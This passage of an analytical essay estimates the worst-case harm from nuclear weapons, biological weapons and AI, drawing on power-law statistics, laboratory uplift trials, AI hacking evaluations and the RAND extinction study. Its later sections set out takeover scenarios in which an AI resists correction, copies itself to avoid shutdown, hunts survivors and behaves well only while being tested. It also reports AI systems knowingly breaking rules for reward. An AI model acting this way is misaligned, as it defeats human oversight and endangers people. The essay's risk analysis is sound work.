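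A nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere only if fusing nitrogen nuclei heated the air faster than electrons lost energy by giving off radiation. The physicists Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up a version of this calculation in 1946. Where they were unsure, they deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that each reaction released as much energy as possible and that all of it stayed to heat the air. Even so, the losses always exceeded the gains. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that a further effect, in which electrons pass energy to light, would make a chain reaction in air impossible. They still recommended more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

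Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, reportedly would not have gone ahead if the chance of destroying the Earth had been higher than about three in a million. In 1979 two physicists at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, ruled the danger out more firmly. They found that igniting the oceans would require a bomb of 20 million megatons and 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans actually contain.

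The calculations made extinction by a single explosion implausible. For the next few decades, most analysts of nuclear war studied blast, fire and fallout. Then, in 1983, a group of scientists including the astronomer Carl Sagan published the first models of nuclear winter. These models greatly raised the plausible death toll, even though the weapons had not changed, and extended it to countries that no missile would hit. Scientists had recognised the effect that now dominates the estimate only 38 years after the destruction of Hiroshima.

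Teller, who had raised the earlier alarm, became a leading critic of this one. He accepted that cooling was possible but argued that too much was uncertain to be sure of it. Further studies in the 1980s supported the general idea but moderated the most extreme predictions of freezing. From 2007, researchers using newer climate models found that the smaller arsenals left after the Cold War could still cause cooling as severe as that of the last ice age. The Los Alamos paper of 2018 then challenged the assumptions about fires behind such predictions.

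Analysts have had eight decades to study nuclear weapons and can estimate the number of warheads to within a reasonable margin, but they are still finding new ways a nuclear war could cause harm. A 2026 study that Jehn cites found that the ground could freeze deeply enough after a nuclear war to disrupt drinking water across much of the Northern Hemisphere.

### The record of biological attacks

The worst recorded harm is a much poorer guide to the ceiling for biological weapons than for nuclear weapons. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites an inventory of 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015, which killed one person in total, and 42 terrorist incidents between 1972 and 2014. The only terrorist incident that killed anyone was the 2001 letter attacks in the United States, in which five people died. Many of the others were threats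 or hoaxes. *From pandemics to preparedness* cites 33 terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019, so the total depends on what the compiler includes.

States have done more damage with biological weapons. Between 1915 and 2000, historians recorded 18 cases in which a state used or may have used them. Japan's attacks on Chinese towns during the Second World War caused an average of 330 casualties each, but one led to a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. Most of the 18 cases came before the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, and several occurred during wars between great powers, so the average rate over the period may not apply today. At least one government had a biological weapons programme for most of the twentieth century, yet the recorded deaths from these weapons are far fewer than those from ordinary bombs.

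Natural diseases have killed many more people. The influenza of 1918 killed over 50 million, and smallpox may have killed ten times as many over the twentieth century. By one estimate, the plague of Justinian in the sixth century killed more than a tenth of the world's population, which would make it a catastrophe. Some Native American peoples lost over 90% of their members after contact with Europeans, often from several diseases at once.

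These cases show how much harm infection can do, but an attacker might not be able to match them. A disease that kills everyone would have to reach remote communities, overcome rare genetic resistance and defeat medical treatment. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that no existing disease combines the worst levels of all the relevant traits, and that there is often an evolutionary trade-off between how deadly a disease is and how easily it spreads. They worry that biotechnology could remove this protection, because a designer doesn't have to follow the path evolution would take. The main uncertainty is whether someone could combine dangerous traits that have so far appeared separately, which can't be determined from the attacks or the natural pandemics.

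Expert opinion doesn't provide a firm ceiling either. In an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, the median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 2% from an engineered pandemic and 0.05% from a natural one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that the answers were probably unreliable, because the organisers didn't train participants to estimate probabilities or correct for who chose to reply.

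### Extrapolating from small attacks

Millett and Snyder-Beattie also tried to calculate the chance of a very deadly attack from the sizes of past ones. They assumed a power law, a pattern in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor. For an attack that kills at least one person, the formula is:

P(deaths ≥ x) = x^(−k)

The exponent k determines how quickly attacks become rarer as the number of deaths rises. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used 0.5 for terrorism with biological and chemical weapons. At that value, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about three times rarer, because 10^0.5 is about 3.2. An attack that kills 1,000 people is about 30 times rarer than one that kills a single person.

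For an attack that kills more than 5 billion people, enough to end civilisation as we know it, the formula gives:

(5,000,000,000)^(−0.5) = 0.000014

That is one attack in 71,000. They assumed one attack a year, so the annual chance is the same. They then guessed that a tenth of such attacks would eventually lead to extinction, for example through the breakdown of society, which made the annual risk of extinction about one in 700,000.

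The same exercise for wars, with an exponent of 0.41, implies that about one war in 9,500 would kill more than 5 billion people. If a new war starts every two years, biological weapons are responsible for a tenth of the worst cases, and a tenth of those lead to extinction, the annual risk of extinction from biological weapons is about one in 2 million.

The exponent of 0.5 appears to come from Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, who analysed attacks around the world since 1968. They had only 19 chemical and biological attacks to work with, and the standard error on the exponent was 0.2. Two years earlier, Clauset and Young (2005), in *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, had used an older version of the same database and arrived at an exponent equivalent to 0.8. (Both papers report a number larger by one, because they describe the chance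 of an exact death toll instead of the chance of exceeding it.) These differences look small, but they matter enormously over such a long extrapolation:

| Exponent k | Source | Chance that one attack kills more than 5 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | One standard error below the 2007 estimate | 1 in 800 |
| 0.5 | 2007 estimate | 1 in 71,000 |
| 0.7 | One standard error above the 2007 estimate | 1 in 6 million |
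| 0.8 | 2005 estimate | 1 in 57 million |

The answer varies by a factor of about 70,000, and the revision between 2005 and 2007 alone multiplied it by 800.

The data are also poorly suited to estimating deaths from biological weapons. Clauset and colleagues counted injuries together with deaths, and their largest case by far was the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, which used a chemical and killed about a dozen people. They recorded more than 5,000 casualties for it, a number they considered erroneously high. The estimate of 5 billion deaths from a biological weapon therefore relies heavily on thousands of injuries from a chemical attack.

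The formula seems too pessimistic about ordinary attacks. With an exponent of 0.5, one attack in ten should kill at least 100 people. That would be six or seven of the 66 crimes and terrorist incidents in the inventory, but none killed that many. One reason is that the fit covered only attacks that hurt somebody, while the assumed rate of one attack a year includes hoaxes and failures.

The war estimate has similar problems. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) fitted three databases of wars and battles and found exponents equivalent to 0.54 to 0.64. These lower the chance that a war kills more than 5 billion people from one in 9,500 to between one in 170,000 and one in 1.6 million. The formula also treats the smallest war as one that kills a single person. If the smallest war on the list killed 1,000 people, x should be measured in thousands, which would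 raise the chance to about one in 560 with the original exponent of 0.41.

A plain power law has no upper limit, whatever its exponent, but a war or an attack can't kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, make this point about wars and adjust their method to allow for it. With an exponent of 0.5, about four-fifths of the attacks that a plain power law puts above 5 billion deaths would kill more than 8 billion people, roughly the world's population.

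The extrapolation is also to an attack a million times larger than any in the data. Past attacks mostly harmed the people they reached directly, while an attack on billions would have to spread by itself. There is no obvious reason why the frequency of the first kind should predict the frequency of the second. Even seismologists, who know that large and small earthquakes come from the same sort of faults, can't determine the largest possible earthquake from a catalogue of past ones.

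Millett and Snyder-Beattie call this their "naive" model and present its results as rough orders of magnitude. They also argue that the uncertainty isn't reassuring, because the data leave out the technological change that worries them most. They are right, and the low figures shouldn't reassure anyone for the same reason. But a number that could be thousands of times too high or too low can't establish a ceiling.

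### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror life, a danger that had barely featured in earlier estimates. Mirror organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Nobody has made one, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. They feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and that natural predators might not keep the bacteria in check. Some of the scientists had previously hoped to create mirror cells, but they now recommended that nobody do so without strong evidence that it would be safe.

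Scientists, funders and officials met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss the warning. There is broad support for not creating a living mirror organism. Much of the debate has been about which related research to restrict, since individual mirror molecules can't reproduce and may be useful in medicine.

Like the nuclear winter papers of 1983, the warning about mirror bacteria raised the plausible worst case without any new attack or weapon. It also weakens one of the better arguments for a low ceiling on biological weapons. Existing resistance often saved people in past pandemics, but humans may have little resistance to an organism unlike any their ancestors met. The evidence is still much weaker than for nuclear weapons, because it comes only from theory and from experiments on the bacteria's components.

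### Scores at two cut-offs

On the logarithmic scale, the death of a tenth of humanity scores 8.9 and extinction scores 9.9. The scores below cover a century and use cut-offs of 1% and 0.1%.

If the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia were one in 1,000 a year (an invented figure), it would be about 10% over the century. The famine would then meet the 1% cut-off if the forecaster gave it at least a 10% chance of following such a war. Counting the famine raises the death toll from 360 million direct deaths to 5.3 billion, and the score for nuclear weapons from 8.6 to 9.7.

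At the 0.1% cut-off, a 1% chance of famine after the war is enough to raise the score. Being more than 99% sure that the famine would not happen is hard to justify when the National Academies committee could not choose between the models. The score is therefore about 9.7, or 9.9 for someone who thinks the war would have at least a 1% chance of causing extinction.

For biological weapons, the forecaster can calculate a score directly from the power law. With one attack a year, the expected number of attacks in a century that kill at least x people is 100 × x^(−k). When this number is small, it is close to the probability of at least one such attack, so the forecaster can set it equal to the cut-off and solve for x. If the exponent k is 0.5, x is 100 million deaths at the 1% cut-off, which gives a score of 8. At the 0.1% cut-off, x exceeds the world's population, so the score is capped at 9.9.

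| Weapon | Worst harm so far | Ceiling at 1% a century | Ceiling at 0.1% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 5.3 | 8.6 to 9.7 | 9.7 to 9.9 |
| Biological | 4.5 | 5.7 to 9.9 | 7.1 to 9.9 |

The biological ranges use exponents from 0.3 to 0.7. The formula is poor, but other evidence gives a similar spread. The 2% chance of extinction in the Oxford survey would justify a score of 9.9 at either cut-off. At the cautious end, Millett and Snyder-Beattie draw on a risk assessment of research with dangerous pathogens. Their figures imply at least a 0.8% chance per century that deliberate misuse of this research will start a pandemic. The same assessment put the deaths from an influenza pandemic at 4 million to 80 million, which would score 6.6 to 7.9 at the 0.1% cut-off. Mirror life makes the top of the range harder to dismiss but doesn't raise it, because the top is already extinction.

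The width of these ranges affects any comparison with AI. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a score of 9.9, uses the 1% cut-off and counts each point of difference as a distance of one. Even if everyone agreed on AI's score, the similarity weight for biological weapons could be from 0.015 to 1.

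## AI's worst case through weapons that already exist

One argument for giving AI a high ceiling requires no guesses about superintelligence. It relies only on weapons that people already understand:

1. AI can help someone make, obtain or set off a weapon, such as an engineered pathogen.
2. A technology's destructive ceiling is at least as high as that of anything it can bring about.
3. So AI's ceiling is at least as high as the weapon's.

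Under this inheritance argument, AI's score is at least as high as the weapon's. If the argument holds for nuclear weapons, AI's score at the 0.1% cut-off is at least 9.7.

The argument moves from "help" in its first line to "bring about" in its second, which is a stronger claim. A street map helps a burglar, but few people would say that it brings about burglaries. The argument works only if AI makes the difference between an attack that fails and one that succeeds, and evidence that AI helps with a single step doesn't show that.

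Advice from a chatbot would help less with a nuclear bomb than with a biological weapon, because the main obstacle to building a bomb is getting the material, such as enriched uranium. Skill matters more for biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, had plenty of money, but its biological weapons failed, partly because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax, a mistake a competent adviser might have noticed.

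### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

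Only 5.2% of the people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference of one person. AI seemed to help most with keeping cells alive, which 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group managed. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the study tracked. Both groups still named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

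The trial is less reassuring than its headline figures. So few people finished that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The models are also well over a year old. Five of the 76 people without AI completed the core tasks, so the need for hands-on skill does not stop every beginner.

In other ways the trial was easier than a real attack. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain the materials secretly or join the tasks into one continuous process. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. This matters a lot for a ceiling because it depends on the most capable person AI could help. A trained virologist would start much closer to being able to make a weapon than an undergraduate, and might be better at noticing when a model was wrong.

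Beginners with AI do far better when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biological security, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. Four of the sets also had scores from experts who used only the internet, and the novices with AI beat those scores on three. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices made the results worse.

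Both results can be true, because a model can give a beginner the right answer to a written problem, but the beginner still has to carry out the procedure by hand and notice when something has gone wrong.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that this obstacle is overstated. The paper was written before the results of the laboratory trial came out, and it criticizes earlier safety assessments that relied on the idea of tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people supposedly can't learn from written instructions. Its main counterexample is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. It also reports that three models from 2024 all gave accurate guidance for recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

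The Norwegian case is good evidence that a determined person can learn difficult procedures, and we may learn little about such a person from eight weeks of paid sessions. But he made an explosive, and nobody in the conversations with the models had to make a virus. Brent and McKelvey show that models could already explain the work before the trial began. In the trial, most people with access to such explanations still failed.

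*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, records one sceptic's argument that models offer no meaningful help beyond ordinary sources of information, and that building a weapon takes practical expertise that AI can't supply. The computer-based results make the claim about information hard to defend. The claim about practical expertise is stronger, though it depends on who the attacker is and how much time they have. The sceptic adds that even capable groups avoid biological weapons because they can't protect themselves and because treaties ban such weapons. That is a reason to expect few attacks, but it doesn't limit how many people the worst one could kill.

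### One step and a whole attack

Help from AI with one step of an attack can do little to raise the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Suppose an attack takes five independent steps and a novice has a 30% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about one in 400. If AI made one step certain, the chance would rise to about one in 120. If AI made four steps certain, it would rise to 30%, but if the novice could not do the remaining step at all, it would still be zero.

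AI systems can now carry out every step of a cyberattack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The institute then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

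Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it.

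*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 narrow tasks at least once but averaged 59% on scenarios that required a complete attack. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because solving a task once is easier than solving it reliably. In a third test, which uses real software and hardware, the model solved none of the challenges in the most difficult category.

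These results are much stronger evidence of completed attacks than anything from the biology laboratory. They also show how quickly a reassuring result can go out of date, since the first success on a weak network was followed within a few months by repeated success on a strong one. But breaking into a company does not launch a missile or release a pathogen. Hacking matters to the inheritance argument mainly as a possible way to obtain a weapon or set one off, and success on a simulated company network is poor evidence of whether AI could break into the systems that control nuclear weapons.

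The evidence supports the claim that AI can help. Nobody has shown publicly that AI's help turns a failed biological attack into a successful one, but a cut-off of 0.1% a century doesn't require proof. To reject the argument at that cut-off, a forecaster has to be more than 99.9% confident that no very deadly attack this century will succeed because of AI's help, and the laboratory trial can't justify that much confidence.

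### Everything inherits the same ceiling

The claim that a technology inherits the ceiling of whatever it can bring about has a different problem, because it applies to almost everything. Uranium enrichment plants need electricity. Chemists worked out how to purify plutonium, and physicists used computers to design the hydrogen bomb. If AI inherits the ceiling of nuclear weapons, so do electricity, chemistry and computing, which would all score at least 9.7 at the 0.1% cut-off.

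This would make the score useless for comparing technologies. In the invented example from the first section, technologies A, B and C had ceilings of 1, 2 and 4, and the estimate for a newcomer with a score of 4 was 84%. If all three were given a score of 4 because of some weapon they had helped to create, they would be equally distant from the newcomer and get the same weight. The estimate would then fall to one in three, the base rate the forecaster would have had without scoring the ceilings.

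AI is exposed to this objection because it is so widely useful. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* describes it as a general-purpose capability that is entering biological research, cyber operations, nuclear stability and military decision-making, which makes it sound more like electricity than a bomb. The paper adds that the risk emerges from interactions rather than from any single field.

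A defender of the argument could reply that AI does much more of the attacker's work than electricity, which can power a laboratory but can't explain why an experiment failed. This difference is real, but under the rule as stated, a technology inherits the full ceiling whether it does nearly all of the work or almost none.

### Scoring only the harm AI adds

The obvious repair is to count only the harm that AI adds. At a given probability cut-off p:

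added harm(p) = ceiling(p) with AI − ceiling(p) without AI

The forecaster needs a fair baseline, because a comparison with a world that never had electricity would count the whole nuclear arsenal as part of electricity's destructive power. One solution is to measure how much a technology worsened the worst case within a fixed period, such as the 30 years after it arrived. Electricity then scores low, because nobody could build a nuclear bomb in 1910, while nuclear weapons still score high. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s, because nuclear weapons were invented and mass-produced.

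The same paper separates two ways that new technology could make a global catastrophe more likely. It could increase humanity's destructive power, or it could increase the chance that someone uses the power that already exists. Nuclear weapons increased destructive power. Much of the help that AI gives to would-be attackers may only increase the chance of use. If a model helps ten more groups make a known pathogen, an attack becomes more likely, but the pathogen is no deadlier.

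Recent cyberattacks are a good example. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. AI has made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker would have lacked. Its head, Richard Horne, had made the same point three weeks earlier, warning that attackers can now exploit long-tolerated flaws on an enormous scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Scale could eventually raise the worst case too, if thousands of attacks at once did damage that no single attack could do.

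Whether more frequent attacks raise the ceiling depends on how the forecaster defined it. If the definition assumes that somebody is trying to kill as many people as possible with the weapons available, then extra attackers make no difference. If the definition uses a probability cut-off, they can make a large difference. The power law for biological attacks from the previous section is a poor forecast, but it shows the effect. With an exponent of 0.5, it gave 100 × x^(−0.5) attacks a century that kill at least x people. If AI doubled the number of attacks without making any of them deadlier, the 100 would become 200:

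| Cut-off per century | Ceiling with one attack a year | Ceiling with two attacks a year | Deaths AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 million | 4 million | 3 million |
| 1% | 100 million | 400 million | 300 million |
| 0.1% | Everyone | Everyone | None |

At the 1% cut-off, AI adds 300 million deaths to the ceiling just by making attacks more common. At the 0.1% cut-off it adds nothing, because the ceiling was already extinction. Taken literally, the repair makes AI look safest where the ceiling for existing weapons is highest, which is odd because AI doubles the chance of extinction in both rows.

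It is probably better to score the two effects separately. The ceiling can be based on an attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible, while a separate attribute records how many people are able to attack. AI would then raise the ceiling only if it made possible a weapon that nobody could have made without it in the same period. A pathogen that combined dangerous traits never found together in nature would count. So would mirror bacteria, if AI greatly shortened the decade or more that scientists thought it would take to make them. The trials with novices provide little evidence about either, because they tested whether beginners could do what experts already know how to do.

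### RAND's three routes to extinction

In May 2025, Vermeer's team at RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examined the most harm AI could do with known methods. The team, made up of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, doubted that forecasts putting a percentage on extinction were much use to governments. They instead tested the hypothesis that no scenario makes AI conclusively an extinction threat. They took three threats often described as existential and asked whether AI could use each one to kill every human.

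The RAND team began with nuclear war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, lists three ways AI might cause one. A government could build AI into its decisions about nuclear weapons, AI could deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical data, or AI could break into the control systems. The team found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction. In Scientific American, Vermeer explains that even if AI launched all existing warheads, they would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs and could not irradiate all of the world's farmland.

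That finding depends on the number of warheads. In The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, says a country could apparently build an arsenal that might cause extinction, if it really wanted to. The RAND team therefore assessed the harm AI could do with existing stocks, which is less than it could do with the largest arsenal a state might build.

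The team was less sure about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone infected, and that AI could make them spread quickly around the world. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, so AI would have to find and kill the survivors. To act in the physical world, it would need human helpers or capable robots. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and did not rule it out.

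The last route was deliberate global warming. The team thought people could survive ordinary climate change by moving, if necessary as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the weight of plastic produced each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Someone would have to make the gases in secret and hide what they were for. The team called this a true extinction threat that could disprove their hypothesis, but said it was unclear how AI would play an important part.

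This is the same problem that the inheritance argument has with electricity. The gases could make the planet uninhabitable whether or not AI organised their production, so the high ceiling comes from the gases. Vermeer himself remarks that humans don't need AI's help to destroy themselves. To raise AI's own score, someone would have to show that people could produce the gases in secret only with AI's help.

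The routes could also be used together, and the three separate verdicts don't establish what a combined attack could do. The Sociable quotes the report's example of a pathogen that would not have to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then hit the places where survivors lived. A much smaller population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction. It would have to aim for extinction and control the relevant physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would also have to persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep running after the people who maintained it had died. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

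Sceptics' main objection is that an AI that wiped out humanity would have to survive without people. One speaker in *Why They Disagree* argues that AI will become superintelligent before it can maintain itself, so if civilisation collapsed, the AI would stop working and some humans would be left. This is a reasonable argument against extinction as long as robots can't run power stations and repair data centres, but it doesn't rule out a catastrophe, because a tenth of humanity could die long before the electricity failed.

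Extinction and near-extinction get almost the same score on the logarithmic scale. The imagined disease that leaves 800,000 survivors scores 9.9, the same as extinction to one decimal place. The team found that AI probably couldn't cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but this is compatible with the estimate of 5.3 billion deaths from famine, which scores 9.7. A forecaster who gave AI a low score because of that finding would be making a serious mistake.

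The RAND team's four requirements also apply only to an AI acting on its own. A terrorist who uses AI as an adviser already has the objective and can do the physical work, and the AI doesn't need to outlive anyone. Such a terrorist may be the more relevant case for harm through existing weapons.

### The reply from the Existential Risk Observatory

A month after the report came out, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, published a reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main objection is that RAND gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to nuclear war, pathogens and warming. By choosing these three routes, the team was in effect predicting the plans of something much more intelligent than itself.

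The objection is sound, because one convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis that no such scenario exists, but three unconvincing ones can't prove it. If AI could kill 5 billion people by one known route, its ceiling is at least that high, but even if it couldn't kill everyone by any of the three, it might still do so by another. The study is therefore much better at setting a minimum for AI's ceiling than a maximum.

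The reply also argues that RAND's test was too strict because it asked about killing everyone directly. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could kill people later, by any method and over any length of time. The comparison is loose because the German army had already invaded. But the criticism is fair, because the study considered only how to kill people and a loss of control could come first.

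Several readers were unconvinced. One asked for a concrete example of a method RAND had missed, and another pointed out that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools. The Observatory admits that its scenarios are speculative and that calculation can do little to prove or disprove them. The lack of an example is weak evidence that no other method exists, though it is fair to ask for one. The physicists who checked in 1946 whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere did not foresee nuclear winter, and they understood their weapon far better than anyone understands a future AI.

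## AI's worst case if systems escape human control

A highly capable AI might invent methods other than those RAND examined in 2025, or take control first and harm people later. The ceiling for loss of control is the most harm AI systems could do by pursuing their own goals against human opposition. It could be higher than the ceiling for any existing weapon, but there are no past cases from which to estimate it.

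### A danger that can plan

The best argument for scoring AI at least as high as nuclear weapons is that AI could respond to what its victims do. Soot from a nuclear war would not be directed at the people who still had food, and in the famine model described earlier, about a billion people survive even the largest war. A pathogen evolves as it spreads, but not toward the goal of killing everyone, so an isolated island might escape. An AI trying to kill people could find out who had survived and why, and then change its method.

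An attack that killed 90% of the 8 billion people alive would leave 800 million survivors. If an AI could repeat it ten times, killing 90% of the remaining people each time, less than one person would be left. But people would adapt, and the last survivors would be the hardest to reach. If each attack killed half as large a share as the one before (90%, then 45%, then 22.5%), about 270 million people would survive all ten.

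Planning therefore makes extinction much more plausible if the AI learns faster than its victims. Planning affects the score less, because the score rounds to 9.9 even if 270 million people survive.

An AI might use up resources that people need to live, even if it didn't hate anyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison to engineers who flood a valley for a hydroelectric dam. They have nothing against the ants that live there, but the ants still drown.

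*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI might come to behave like this. It is hard to specify exactly what we want. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then he could no longer eat. Whatever goal an AI has, it will probably achieve more of it by staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping that goal unchanged. If it can also improve its own design, it might quickly become far more intelligent than people. If its makers then tried to correct a mistake in its goal, the AI would have a reason to resist and might be clever enough to succeed.

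### Four premises and the objections to them

This argument supports a very high ceiling only if four things could all be true:

1. Some AI system becomes much better than people at planning, research and persuasion.
2. Its aims conflict with human survival.
3. It gets the means to do enormous physical harm.
4. Human countermeasures fail.

There is decent evidence that AI could become capable enough. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who estimated a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many experts now expect this within a decade. Progress could speed up further if AI took over AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, considers how close Anthropic's models were to doing this in July 2026. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of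 catastrophe from those models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The main objection is that intelligence alone doesn't produce overwhelming power. Even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production, so an AI would still need a factory to make a new weapon. The political scientist James Fearon also asks how anyone can define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, we can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. That is a good reason not to dismiss superintelligence, but it doesn't help much with the score, because someone who had never heard of viruses couldn't have worked out how many people one might kill.

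It is less clear that an AI's aims would conflict with human survival. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. But an AI could understand those values and not act on them. Rendall and colleagues point to incidents in 2026 in which AI systems knowingly broke rules in pursuit of reward, the score a system gets in training for doing well. These incidents show that developers don't fully control what their systems aim at, though cheating for a better score is very different from wanting to eliminate humanity.

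Even an AI with hostile aims might not want to kill everyone. In 2022, 169 forecasters estimated the chances of various disasters and explained their reasons in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar's summary of the AI arguments, written with the institute, includes the argument that millions of people live very remotely and an AI would have little incentive to make the great effort needed to kill them. This is a good reply to the argument about planning, because an AI that can hunt for survivors can also decide that they aren't worth the effort. Other forecasters answered that survivors could die as a side effect, for example if an AI cooled the Earth for its own purposes.

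An AI's aims don't affect the score if the ceiling is defined as the harm it could do if it tried to do as much as possible. If the definition instead excludes outcomes below a certain probability, an AI that could kill everyone but almost certainly wouldn't aim to may get a low score.

An AI also needs a way to act in the physical world. The tournament's forecasters suggested nuclear weapons, engineered diseases, attacks on supply chains, tiny robots and technologies that don't exist yet. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI could recruit people, for example by sending copies of itself to a weak government with instructions for running them and a promise of world domination. But people can refuse to help, and they can keep AI away from missiles and laboratories. Some forecasters thought they would, because handing over critical systems would look too risky. Others expected people to hand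 over control because AI would be so much more efficient.

The last premise is that people could not stop the AI once they realised what it was doing. Switching it off might not work if it had already copied itself across the internet or persuaded someone to leave it running. Rendall and colleagues compare people trying to control a determined superintelligence with gorillas trying to control humans. The comparison is useful but unfair in one respect. Unlike the gorillas, people may get to build the AI, choose its training, test it first and use weaker AIs to help control it, at least until it becomes too capable. However, an AI that knows it is being tested can behave well until the test is over.

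The philosopher Joe Carlsmith put probabilities on a similar series of steps up to 2070. Hadshar's article includes his figures, in which each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI systems capable of advanced planning, at a reasonable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive | 40% |
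| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| All four | about 14% |

A trillion dollars of damage could be far less serious than the death of a tenth of humanity. For extinction, Hadshar lists Carlsmith's estimate as 5%, which would give AI a score of 9.9 at either the 1% or the 0.1% cut-off. If a sceptic halved all four probabilities and the remaining steps to extinction were as likely as before, the 5% would be divided by 16, giving about 0.3%. That is below the 1% cut-off but well above 0.1%, so moderate doubts about every premise can lower the score at one cut-off and leave it unchanged at the other.

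### The case for a much lower score

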